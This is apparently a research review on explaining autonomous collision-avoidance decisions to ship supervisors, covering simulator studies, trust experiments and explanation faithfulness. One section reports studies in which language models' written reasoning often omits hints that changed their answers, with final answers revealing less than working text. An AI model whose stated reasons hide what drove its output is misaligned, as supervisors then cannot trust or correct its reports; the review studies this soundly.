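Errors in perception are more dangerous, because the explanation repeats them. The planner calculates from the positions that the sensors and tracking software supply. If they place the ferry 300 metres too far away, the message may accurately report the planner's calculation of half a nautical mile of clearance when the real figure is much smaller, and nothing in the wording will reveal the error. Jose and colleagues did not test this, because their simulation assumed perfect knowledge of where the other vessels were. Those vessels also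 sailed in straight lines and never took avoiding action.

### Four officers try it

Jose and colleagues showed the system to four experienced mariners who held, or had held, senior deck officer certificates. Each watched four simulated encounters in calm water, two with one other vessel and two with several. They could pause and rewind the video before deciding whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre.

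They generally rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, but were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to decide. They liked having an alternative to compare, though three of the four wanted to choose it themselves, and one said that alternatives involving slowing down were unnecessary because ships rarely do that to avoid a collision. Their answers suggested that reading explanations adds to the workload, which simulator experiments have examined more closely. One officer barely looked at the explanation in the first encounter because the track on the chart was clear enough. Another thought that explanations could save time when several ships were involved.

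The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in the same encounter, where two vessels approached head-on. The officers wanted to radio the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that departs from the COLREGs. An explanation based on the planner's seven costs could not have addressed that objection, because none of them represents a radio call.

A study of four people can reveal problems like this one and show that experienced officers are able to use the display, but it is too small to show how common their reactions are. If three out of four officers decline, the true share among similar officers could be anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent (the usual 95 per cent interval). The study also cannot show that explanations improved anyone's decisions, because it had no comparison group working without them. Jose and colleagues warn that some of the enthusiasm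 may be due to novelty.

### Explaining a learned system from outside

One way to explain a neural network is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. An engineer records what the network does in thousands of situations and fits a readable model, such as a tree of yes-or-no questions, to the records. Jose and colleagues cite a study by Gjærum and colleagues (2021), who used linear model trees to explain a program that had learned to dock a ship. Such a tree sorts situations into groups and gives each group a simple formula.

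The engineer can measure how often the surrogate and the network agree. If they choose the same action in 9,500 of 10,000 test situations, the 500 disagreements may still be the unusual situations in which a supervisor most wants an explanation. The two may also agree for different reasons. The surrogate might turn away because there is a large vessel ahead, while the network turns away because of the vessel's wake, and the two nearly always occur together in the test data. Rudin's argument for interpretable models is strongest here, because if the readable model is good enough, the operator could use it instead of the network.

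Feature-importance scores rank the inputs by how much each one affected an output, usually by hiding or changing an input and measuring how the output changes. A score might show that the upper left of the camera image mattered most when the ship turned, but not how the network classified that patch. The scores can also mislead when inputs overlap. If radar and camera both detect the same ferry, hiding either one may change nothing, so both can score near zero although the ferry caused the turn. An operator given such scores should ask whether the maker also hid inputs in groups.

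The newest kind of explanation is a verbal rationale, in which the system writes out reasons in ordinary language. A rationale is the easiest kind of explanation to read and believe, but its wording does not show whether it is true. Researchers test rationales mainly by changing an input and checking whether the stated reason changes with it, or by changing the stated reason and checking whether the behaviour changes.

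### Stated reasons in language models

Language models are easy to run thousands of times, so the largest tests have used them. In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to another answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

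In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models and 498 questions. The hints changed an answer 10,276 times. The worst model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of these cases and the best model's in 89.9 per cent, and larger models were not clearly better. Models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

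These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, broader criteria and possible changes to the model explain the difference. His two scoring methods gave averages of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent on the same transcripts, and for one model they gave 68.3 and 98.9 per cent. A maker's claim that its system's explanations are "90 per cent faithful" therefore means little unless the maker also says what it changed in the inputs and who judged the answers.

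An operator should also ask which text the maker tested. Reasoning models write a long working text before a shorter final answer, and a supervisor may see only the answer. By a rough keyword count, the working text mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of cases, while the final answer mentioned it in about 28.6 per cent. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but final answers also tend to be short, which could explain part of the gap. In either case, a supervisor who sees only the final answer is missing information that the maker could have stored.

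Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced a large network. They ran other tests on rationales that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole rationale with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In another, they retrained the model to forget a single step of the reasoning. The results often contradicted the hint test. For one small model, at least half of the rationales they could check with the forgetting test contained a step that affected the answer.

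They also sampled the same model repeatedly. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one rationale mentioned the hint rose to nearly 90 per cent after 16 attempts for one model, but stayed below 50 per cent for two others. More attempts made little difference when the hints were hidden in the formatting.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omission and falsehood are different faults, and an operator should treat them differently. Follow-up questions may complete an incomplete explanation, but they won't correct a false one. The difference matters less to a supervisor with three minutes to act. If the system turned because of a faulty position signal and its message mentions only the ferry, the supervisor will check the ferry rather than the position signal.

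### Stated reasons in cars and robots

Some driving systems, called vision-language-action models, now write a reason and plan a path from the same camera images. They are a closer comparison for ships than a multiple-choice test because their output is a movement.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the stated reasons of four such models. They might turn "nudge left due to the stopped truck" into "nudge right", keep the images the same, and measure how far the planned path moved. Models can react to any change of wording, so the researchers subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For a scene s and an edit T,

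Δ(s) = d_T(s) − d_paraphrase(s),

where d is the average distance between the old path and the new one. To judge whether a shift was large, they compared it with the shift they got by blanking the cameras.

They also ran a simpler check that involved no editing. Whenever a model's stated plan was to go left or right, they looked at which side its path ended on. The table gives both results for three of the models on the same set of real driving scenes. The percentages in the middle column are calculated from the distances Manalu and colleagues report.

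| Model | Path shift after rewriting the stated decision, as a share of the shift from blanking the cameras | Paths that ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

The two measures rank the models in opposite orders. AutoVLA's statements predict the car's path well (187 of 202 were right on a second set of scenes), but rewriting them hardly changes the path. Deleting the text shifted the path more than twice as far as reversing its meaning did. The images probably produce both the text and the path, with the text having little influence of its own. A supervisor could use such statements to anticipate what the car will do, but could not correct the car by correcting its stated reasons. In the Alpamayo models, the content of the text has somewhat more influence, but the stated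 direction predicts which side the car ends up on no better than chance. The measure may partly explain this result, since a car that nudges right on a road that bends left will still end up on the left.

In a third test, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had cited, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images. The model's new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but its new path did not always match the new reason.

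Other work suggests why. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, some designs produce the text and the path from shared visual features without making the path depend on the text, partly because writing out reasons is too slow for real-time driving. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier findings that driving planners hardly changed their output when the images were badly corrupted, but reacted strongly to changes in the car's own speed. If the explanation from such a planner gives a pedestrian as the reason for slowing down, that reason may be false even though the pedestrian is there. An operator can ask the maker whether the part that plans the path receives the text as an input. If it doesn't, the text is at best a description of a path that was planned without it.

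High scores for reasoning don't show that a model's explanations are true either. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models what caused a car's behaviour in recorded scenes, and separately measured how accurately each model planned a path. The two results were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.1, though 13 models is a small sample). The model with the most accurate paths came seventh on the questions. Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory rationales, and its path stayed the same. They tried this on only one scene, so the moderate effect that Manalu and colleagues found across hundreds of scenes is better evidence about that model.

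A rationale can also help a system perform well without being a true account of how it works. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call a rationale functional if it helps performance and faithful if it is a true account. On 200 driving samples, they compared an Alpamayo model before and after further training. The training often improved the path even where a human judge thought the reasoning was no better, or worse. Foutter and colleagues then trained a model to keep its description of the scene, its justification and its path consistent with one another. It was 1.6 times as responsive to altered scenes as a leading model. They point out that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, because a system can choose its path first and then write a matching story.

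A robot's written reasoning can control its actions if the robot is designed that way. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated robot arm that reasons in plain text. The researchers corrupted the arm's instructions, which lowered its success rate. They then gave it the reasoning it would have written from the correct instructions, which restored 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. In these tasks only the language specified the goal, so the arm could not have inferred it from the images. A supervisor could correct such an arm by editing its reasoning, but a wrong edit would misdirect it just as effectively. Even a plan that controls the arm may not describe what happens next, since the gripper can slip. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines unfaithfulness in robots broadly enough to include this gap between the written plan and the physical result.

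None of these experiments involved a ship, and results differed sharply between models that look similar from outside. A shipping company should therefore ask the maker to run the same tests on the software it is buying. The company can run one test itself, comparing stated manoeuvres with the ship's actual track, using only the ship's messages and position record. A few hundred voyages would show how reliably a message such as "turning to starboard" is followed by that turn.

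### Making a stated fact count

Engineers can build a link that forces a system's written reason to influence its path. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) left a driving planner unchanged and added a second model that fills in a fact sheet about the scene, with entries such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. A written rule then removes any candidate path that contradicts the sheet. If the sheet lists a red light, for example, the rule rejects paths that cross the stop line. Whenever the rule changes the car's path, an engineer can trace the change to a particular fact and check that fact against the map.

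The model often got the facts wrong. On real images it missed about a third of red lights and described the road as clear in one of every five scenes where the car had to stop. So the link makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

It is also unclear how much the facts improved the driving. In a set of difficult scenes, the rule raised the planner's score by 2.4 points on a scale that combines collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort. Jain and colleagues also tested a control that altered the path in the same scenes without using any facts. The rule scored 2.0 points higher than the control, but that margin could be due to chance. When they supplied perfectly accurate facts, the margin grew to 3.6 points and was statistically reliable. In a stronger version of the system, a limit based on the stated free distance made almost no difference in the difficult scenes and lowered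 the score in ordinary ones by 2.0 points.

The same design would suit a ship. One program could report "vessel, bearing 040, 600 metres", and a written rule could reject any route that passes too close to that vessel. The supervisor would then get a reason that is faithful by construction and could compare it with the radar. However, the ship may make some unnecessary turns.

### Disclosures that need no view inside

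An operator who cannot check a system's reasons can still check a good deal about its behaviour.

The operator should first ask for the operational envelope, the set of conditions in which the maker has shown that the ship as a whole operates safely. Its limits are most useful when the ship can measure them. If the limit is "visibility above two nautical miles" rather than "good visibility", the ship can trigger an alarm and the supervisor doesn't have to guess.

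The test records behind those limits should include the software version and the number of trials. If a ship handles 300 separate crossing encounters without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 3 in 300, or 1 per cent, by the usual rule of thumb. A fleet that meets 10,000 such encounters a year could still have up to 100 failures. The evidence applies only to encounters like those in the tests, and it weakens when the maker retrains the software.

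Many perception programs report a confidence with each detection, for instance "vessel, 90 per cent". The operator should ask how often such detections turn out to be right. If the number is honest, about 900 of every 1,000 detections labelled "90 per cent" will be real vessels. The maker can sort detections into bands and average the errors:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × | share correct in band b − average confidence in band b |,

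where n_b is the number of detections in a band and N the total. A result near zero is good, but it can hide trouble. Suppose that 800 of those 1,000 detections happened by day and 760 of them were right, while 200 happened at dusk and only 140 were right. Overall, exactly 90 per cent are right. Yet the figure is too low for daytime, when 95 per cent are right, and far too high for dusk, when only 70 per cent are. The operator should therefore ask for separate results for darkness, rain and small boats.

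Sensor status is simpler still. For each sensor, the display can show when the last data arrived, whether the signal is degraded and whether it disagrees with another sensor. It would not show that the software had misclassified a kayak as a wave in images from a working camera, so an independent source helps. Zhang and colleagues describe a European proposal to save money by supplementing ships' sensors with sensors on shore. A shore radar could also help a supervisor check the ferry's position as reported by the ship's software.

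Logs can be used to test explanations as well as to reconstruct events. A good log stores the sensor data, the software version, the settings, every command and every message that the ship sent, all with times from the same clock. With these, and any random numbers that the software used, the maker can run the same moment again. To test an explanation that the ship turned because of the ferry, an investigator can ask the maker to remove the ferry from the recorded data, rerun the software and see whether the ship still turns.

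## How disclosure affects supervisors: simulator experiments and surveys

Engineers can test whether an explanation is true by running the software, but researchers have to watch people use the explanation to find out whether it helps. In most experiments, supervisors who saw more of a system's reasoning accepted more of its good advice. There is much less evidence that they reject more of its bad advice, although catching bad advice is a large part of a supervisor's job.

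### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

Many researchers grade how much a display discloses using the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Its three levels roughly match the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving, comprehending and projecting. The ship in this table is invented.

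| Level | What the supervisor learns | A ship giving way to a ferry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing and what it is trying to achieve | "Turning 25° to starboard to keep clear of the ferry" |
| 2 | Why it chose that action | "On the present course the ferry would pass at 0.1 nautical miles" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen | "Ferry passes at 0.5 nautical miles in six minutes" |

*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) applies the same three questions to ships: what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Researchers in this field call all of this "transparency". Endsley uses the term more narrowly, only for levels 1 and 3, and calls level 2 "explainability".

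The levels are usually cumulative, so a level 3 display also shows everything from levels 1 and 2. That makes many results hard to interpret. If people do better with level 3 than with level 1, either the reasons or the forecasts may have helped them.

### Measuring awareness, workload and decisions

There are two common ways to measure situation awareness. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation and asks questions with right and wrong answers, such as which vessel will pass closest. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate themselves afterwards on how much the situation demanded of their attention, how much attention they had to give and how well they understood it. The usual score is

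awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

SART is easier to use because it doesn't interrupt the task, but people can wrongly feel well informed. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite a direct comparison in which SAGAT captured what people knew, while SART more closely reflected their confidence. They also cite evidence that SART's demand and supply ratings partly measure workload.

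For workload itself, most researchers use a NASA questionnaire, the Task Load Index. Participants rate six kinds of load, such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration, from 0 to 100. They then compare the six in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and say which of each pair contributed more:

workload = Σ (rating × number of pairs won) / 15.

If someone rates mental demand at 80 and picks it in all five of its pairs, that rating adds about 27 points to the total. Some researchers also track eye movements, since people tend to look longer at a display that takes more effort to process.

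To measure decisions, researchers let the system give wrong advice some of the time. They count H, the share of right proposals that people accept, and F, the share of wrong proposals that people accept. Signal detection theory turns these into two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. The first number, d′, is sensitivity, or how well people tell right proposals from wrong ones. The second, c, is bias, and the further it falls below zero, the more inclined people are to agree whatever the advice.

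An overall accuracy figure can leave out what matters most on a ship. In this invented example, a collision-avoidance system makes 100 proposals, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| | Less disclosure | More disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 70 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 84 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| Bias, c | −0.45 | −0.72 |

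With more disclosure, accuracy and sensitivity both rise slightly, but the ship carries out ten bad manoeuvres instead of eight. Accepting a bad manoeuvre can cause a collision, whereas rejecting a good one usually loses some time. A maker that reports only overall accuracy could honestly call the display on the right an improvement.

### Navigators supervising collision avoidance

Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from other industries. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) found 17 experiments published since 2000 that compared more and less disclosure in safety-critical work. About half were military and none came from shipping. Twelve used students or other people without professional experience of the task, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

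The results depended partly on what participants had to do. Disclosure looked promising when they responded to the system's proposals or supervised it and stepped in, but there was less sign of a benefit when they only watched. Only nine of the experiments measured situation awareness, and several of those found no effect. Workload rose in just two experiments, and in one of them the rise came mainly from ratings of physical demand, apparently because participants had more text to read.

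Some of the most useful experiments in that review studied licensed operators in nuclear control rooms. Operators rated their awareness higher when the automation reported both what equipment had failed and why than when it reported only the failure or nothing. This is some of the clearer evidence that giving reasons helps, although the ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge. According to *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, which presents the experiments, the benefits did not extend to an agent that ran whole procedures by itself. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that operators with separate displays of that agent's activities detected fewer process deviations and checked the system less. A ship that plans and carries out its own manoeuvres is more like this agent than like a single automated valve.

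Van de Merwe then studied the question for ships in the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. The work began with observations of 11 navigators and interviews about how they avoid collisions. Van de Merwe and colleagues used a standard model of information processing to divide automated collision avoidance into stages, and designed layers of information that show the system's reasoning at each stage. Five navigators helped develop the display.

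In the controlled experiment that followed, 34 navigators supervised a collision-avoidance system in realistic traffic situations. The research team examined how disclosure and complexity influenced the navigators, and published a journal article on the experiment in 2024. Disclosure affected situation awareness and task performance, but not mental workload. The thesis concludes that insight into a system's reasoning is an important prerequisite for safe supervision.

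This simulator experiment is better evidence for a shipping company than most of the earlier work, because the participants were navigators doing a task from their own job. But it is only one experiment, and a navigator who knows more about what the software is doing isn't necessarily better at noticing its mistakes.

The workload result differs from the impression of the four officers in the study by Jose and colleagues (2026), who felt that reading explanations added to their work. The form of the explanation may account for some of the difference, because a sentence takes time to read, while a symbol on the chart may save the supervisor from working something out.

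Madsen's group tested a similar idea with less encouraging results. *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration* (2023) illustrates the problem with the example of a car that suddenly tells its driver to move into the opposite lane, which most people would refuse to do because they wouldn't understand why. In the study, seven students training as deck officers saw a suggested route in a bridge simulator, with very little explanation.

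In a larger study two years later, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) developed layers of labels, diagrams and simulations for the navigator's display. They tested the layers on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator, and used SAGAT to measure what participants knew. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next. But the layers did not improve awareness evenly across its three levels, and Madsen and colleagues noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. This is worrying in a supervisor, because someone who has stopped making decisions adds little protection, however well they understand the display.

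### Accepting good advice, rejecting bad advice

The most detailed evidence on wrong advice comes from a series of experiments at the University of Western Australia on choosing drones and other uncrewed vehicles for missions. Participants see two vehicles on a map and pick the better one based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it. Weather and other factors change these figures. A program called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A, and participants either accept it or choose Plan B.

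With low disclosure, the display shows how much weight the Recommender gave to each of the three measures. With high disclosure, it also shows which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each measure, the factors it included, the effect of each factor and the resulting score. This makes errors visible. For example, if the Recommender left out rain on one vehicle's route, the rain symbol appears on the map but not on the Recommender's graph.

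Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave this task to 131 students. The Recommender was right on 75 per cent of missions. With high disclosure, participants used its advice more accurately, trusted it more, decided faster and reported less workload.

A year later, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reported less clear results from two further experiments with a Recommender that was right 80 per cent of the time. In one, high disclosure raised the share of good advice that 73 students accepted from 88 to 92 per cent. It did not improve their rejection of bad advice, which was lowest with high disclosure, though that difference could be chance. Their bias towards agreeing rose clearly (c fell from −0.30 to −0.48). In the other experiment, 88 students again accepted more good advice and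 decided faster, with no change in how much bad advice they rejected.

The team then pooled these two experiments with four of its earlier ones. On average, high disclosure improved sensitivity, speed, workload and trust, but it also increased bias. The gain in sensitivity came from accepting more good advice, not from rejecting more bad advice.

This pooled analysis is the most recent quantitative summary among these studies, and it is useful because it includes the disappointing results. But it covers one laboratory, one task and mainly students. An earlier meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues draws on wider research. Tatasciore and colleagues cite it, with two narrative reviews, as showing that disclosure can be associated with more accurate use of automation without slowing decisions or increasing workload.

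The 2025 experiments found no improvement in how often participants rejected wrong recommendations, but they could have missed a small one. Each participant saw only about 10 wrong recommendations and 40 right ones, so the experiments measured rejection less precisely than acceptance. The results do make a large improvement unlikely.

In an experiment with multiple uncrewed vehicles, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that more disclosure increased participants' bias and made them less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling right advice from wrong.

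### Why explanations sometimes catch errors

Some studies found the opposite. In their 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment on defending a military base in which disclosure helped participants accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of how people judge tutoring feedback, cites research in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong, so they relied on it less blindly.

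People's expectations of the system seem to explain part of the difference. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2024), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues told participants beforehand how reliable the Recommender was. They compared level 2 with level 3, so any difference was due to the added forecasts. When the Recommender was less reliable, the forecasts helped people accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. When it was highly reliable, the forecasts did not stop people from accepting its bad advice. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants didn't examine the extra information closely enough.

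A collision-avoidance system has to be very reliable before anyone lets it steer a ship, but supervisors are least likely to check a system's reasons when it is very reliable. A company could counter this with drills in which the simulator occasionally proposes a bad manoeuvre, so that supervisors have recent experience of finding one.

The effect of an explanation also depends on whether the supervisor can compare it with something else. *AI Knows Best?* cites research in which misleading pictures were often more persuasive than errors in text, and a wrong picture combined with wrong text could doubly mislead people. People were more likely to question the AI when the picture and text disagreed. On a ship, a chart overlay and a written reason may rely on the same faulty data, so the supervisor also needs an independent source, such as an unprocessed radar picture.

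The benefit of disclosure also depended on practice in the 2025 experiment with 88 students. It improved sensitivity and speed among those who received it in their last set of 50 missions, but made no difference to those who received it in their first. A shipping company that installs a new explanation display should therefore not expect much from it in the first week. Tatasciore and colleagues also note that disclosure did not offset the harm that time pressure or competing tasks did to people's decisions, so the company should not rely on the display when supervisors are rushed.

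In the 2024 study, about half of the participants also saw whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each answer. These confidence labels brought no overall benefit. When confidence was lower, participants rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good advice. McGuirl and Sarter found something similar among pilots who received advice about icing. Those who saw the system's current confidence were less likely to follow its advice blindly, but many said they always disagreed when confidence was low, even though the system was sometimes right. Confidence labels are more useful when they prompt people to check the advice than when people accept or reject it based on the label alone.

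### Explanations on request

A display can show explanations only when the supervisor asks for them. Jose and colleagues suggest this may suit ships because it would limit the extra workload. The 2025 drone experiments tested the idea by letting participants choose between low and high disclosure on each mission.

High disclosure did not improve participants' decisions. They chose it on only 39 per cent of missions in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other, although it took no extra time and hardly cluttered the screen. In the two experiments, 16 and 24 per cent of participants never chose it. Participants asked for it more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

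That pattern suggests that a supervisor at sea may open the explanation for a crowded crossing but skip it for a single ferry on a clear day, even if the ferry is carrying 400 people and the system has misjudged its speed. A company that prefers explanations on request could still have the most important ones appear automatically, for instance whenever two sensors disagree or the proposed route would pass close to another vessel.

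Changing how a system presents information may help supervisors more than changing how much it discloses. In 2025, Wang and colleagues asked 18 students and researchers to monitor a simulated car and a simulated drone using screens, a vest that vibrated to show the direction of hazards, or both. Awareness ratings were higher with the vest than with screens alone, and workload did not rise. Monitoring the drone was harder, probably because hazards could also come from above and below. But the experiment did not test explanations, and participants rated their own awareness on the SART questionnaire. They gave higher ratings even when the screens were off, so the vest may have increased their confidence more than their knowledge.

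### What seafarers say

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed seafarers and nautical students through the Antwerp Maritime Academy between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch, and 31 of the 62 who reported their sea service had more than six years.

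Respondents imagined being a ship's master whom the officer of the watch had called to the bridge too late. They looked at chart and traffic images and wrote down what they noticed and what they would do. Then they saw the same images with the output of a "maritime assistant", which showed a decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. One scenario was a clear encounter with an obvious rule to follow, while the other had four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy nearby.

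After each scenario, respondents filled in a questionnaire about trust. They mostly disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about positive statements about it. Their trust did not differ significantly between the scenarios (p = 0.936). They found the output easy to understand, and generally disagreed that it had changed what they intended to do. Older and more experienced respondents were not significantly more anxious about technology or less trusting, though with 66 people in five age groups the survey could easily have missed a difference.

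These results are weak evidence of how seafarers would react to a working system. Jirak and colleagues staged the assistant and made its explanations to match the correct decision. It never made a mistake, so one would expect trust to stay stable. Most respondents had also judged the situations correctly before they saw the assistant, so they seldom had a reason to change their minds. Because there was no comparison group without explanations, the survey cannot show what the explanations contributed. The 100 people who dropped out may also have been less interested in such an assistant than those who finished.

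In their written comments, respondents liked the idea of a tool that would help officers build a picture of the traffic and leave them more time for factors the assistant didn't know about. They worried about failed sensors, jammed or falsified satellite positions, extra alarms, and encounters that develop in several steps. One feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself". Others expected junior officers to lose the chance to learn to judge traffic for themselves.

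Some respondents also saw an advantage for junior officers, because they thought the assistant would make these officers more confident. But a junior officer who feels more confident because the assistant agrees may also stop practising the judgment needed when it is wrong.

In interviews, Swedish navigators who had tried a commercial system that suggests changes of course and speed described it as an adviser that helps them see how a traffic situation could unfold. This fits the preference for forecasts that Madsen and colleagues found. But like the 11 navigators van de Merwe interviewed, their experience is from the bridge, and their preferences may not apply to a remote operations centre. An operator there has no window, cannot feel the ship move and may be watching several vessels, so they may need more help seeing the present situation before forecasts are of much use.

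### Wishes compared with performance

Seafarers are right to worry about over-reliance. The Antwerp respondents described the same problem that the drone experiments measured as bias and that Madsen and colleagues saw as passive decision-making among similar people. The respondents also worried about faulty inputs, where there is a gap in the evidence. The Recommender's errors were mistakes in calculation, which participants could find by comparing its graph with a correct map. If a ship's position signal is wrong, the map may be wrong too.

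People are less reliable judges of which display will help them. Madsen's participants preferred forecasts, but their awareness did not improve in every respect. Students in the pooled drone experiments trusted the system more and found it easier to use with high disclosure, but were no better at catching its errors. When opening explanations was optional, they left most of them unopened. Satisfaction cannot replace a test of officers' decisions, but it still matters because officers will ignore or switch off a display they dislike.

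A shipping company can run such a test before it buys a system. It needs a simulator, some of its own supervisors, and a set of proposals that includes enough wrong ones to measure how often supervisors catch them. If 20 supervisors each reviewed 10 wrong proposals, the company would have 200 chances to see whether they catch the errors. Half of the supervisors could work with explanations and half without, and some of the errors should start with a faulty sensor. The company should compare how many bad manoeuvres each group accepted, and treat faster decisions as a benefit only if the group with explanations did not accept more of them.

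## How unexplained refusals and non-answers affect trust: experiments

In the simulator studies, supervisors judged proposals the system had already made. A system can also decline an order or not reply at all, which leaves supervisors with no proposal to judge. Most experiments on refusals use chatbots or robots in games, and they measure how people feel about a refusal much more often than what people do next.

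### A robot that delays its help

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game alongside a robot. For about 20 minutes, players searched a building and put out fires. They could handle half of the fires alone but needed the robot's help with the rest. Halfway through, the robot did not come when a player called it to one of those fires. Unknown to the player, it was helping someone else leave the building. It became available again 30 seconds later.

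Nineteen players received only the message "I'm busy" from the robot. The other 19 read that the robot couldn't come right now because it first had to help someone evacuate. During the game, players rated their trust in the robot nine times on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Average trust | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |
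| Share of the loss recovered | 51% | 98% |

The last row is calculated from the others:

share recovered = (end − just after) / (before − just after).

Giving a reason for the refusal did little to reduce the initial drop in trust. Trust fell by 3.85 points without a reason and by 3.21 points with one. Webb and colleagues call these drops comparable, though a study this small could easily miss a modest difference. They suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal at once and weigh the reason only later. If so, a reason may come too late to influence a supervisor who has a minute to decide whether to take manual control.

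By the end of the game, trust was higher in the group that was given the reason (p = 0.026). The other group still recovered half of the trust it had lost, presumably because the robot went back to helping. But good performance repairs trust slowly. Webb and colleagues cite a study by Alhaji and colleagues in which trust in an industrial robot rose gradually while the robot worked properly and fell by a larger amount after each mistake.

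Both groups got a reply. "I'm busy" confirms that the call arrived and that the robot is running, and it suggests a cause. Besides giving a reason, the longer message acknowledged the request, and the word "first" implied that the robot would come afterwards. Some of the recovery may be due to that implied promise, in which case a ship that replied "Unable for 30 seconds" might get part of the benefit without giving any reason.

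A longer questionnaire, with 20 questions and a score out of 100, produced a less encouraging result. Between the first questionnaire and the one after the game, the average score fell by 6.35 points in the "I'm busy" group and by 5.79 points in the group given the reason. The difference of about half a point is hardly evidence of a benefit, although Webb and colleagues treat the result as support for the explanation because only the fall in the "I'm busy" group was statistically significant (p = 0.047, against 0.090). Players also completed the first questionnaire before they had trained with the robot, so it recorded their expectations more than their experience.

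The groups did differ on some individual questions. Ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rose in the group given the reason and fell in the group that wasn't. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with real rover robots, people whose robot did not help at a critical moment doubted its willingness as well as its ability. An unexplained refusal seems to raise both doubts. For a ship's supervisor, the equivalent of unwillingness might be software that follows somebody else's priorities, such as the shipowner's fuel targets.

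### Rare and frequent refusals

The firefighting robot declined only once. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested repeated refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 general questions, on topics such as health, law and finance, with an AI system's answers. Half of the answers were true and half were false. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw two or four. Half of the people who saw refusals read only that the system was unable to answer. The rest also read that it had found conflicting information or too little relevant information.

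People rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. When there were two refusals, giving a reason raised the average rating of a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, the average rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Even with a reason, the average stayed below 2, near the bottom of the scale.

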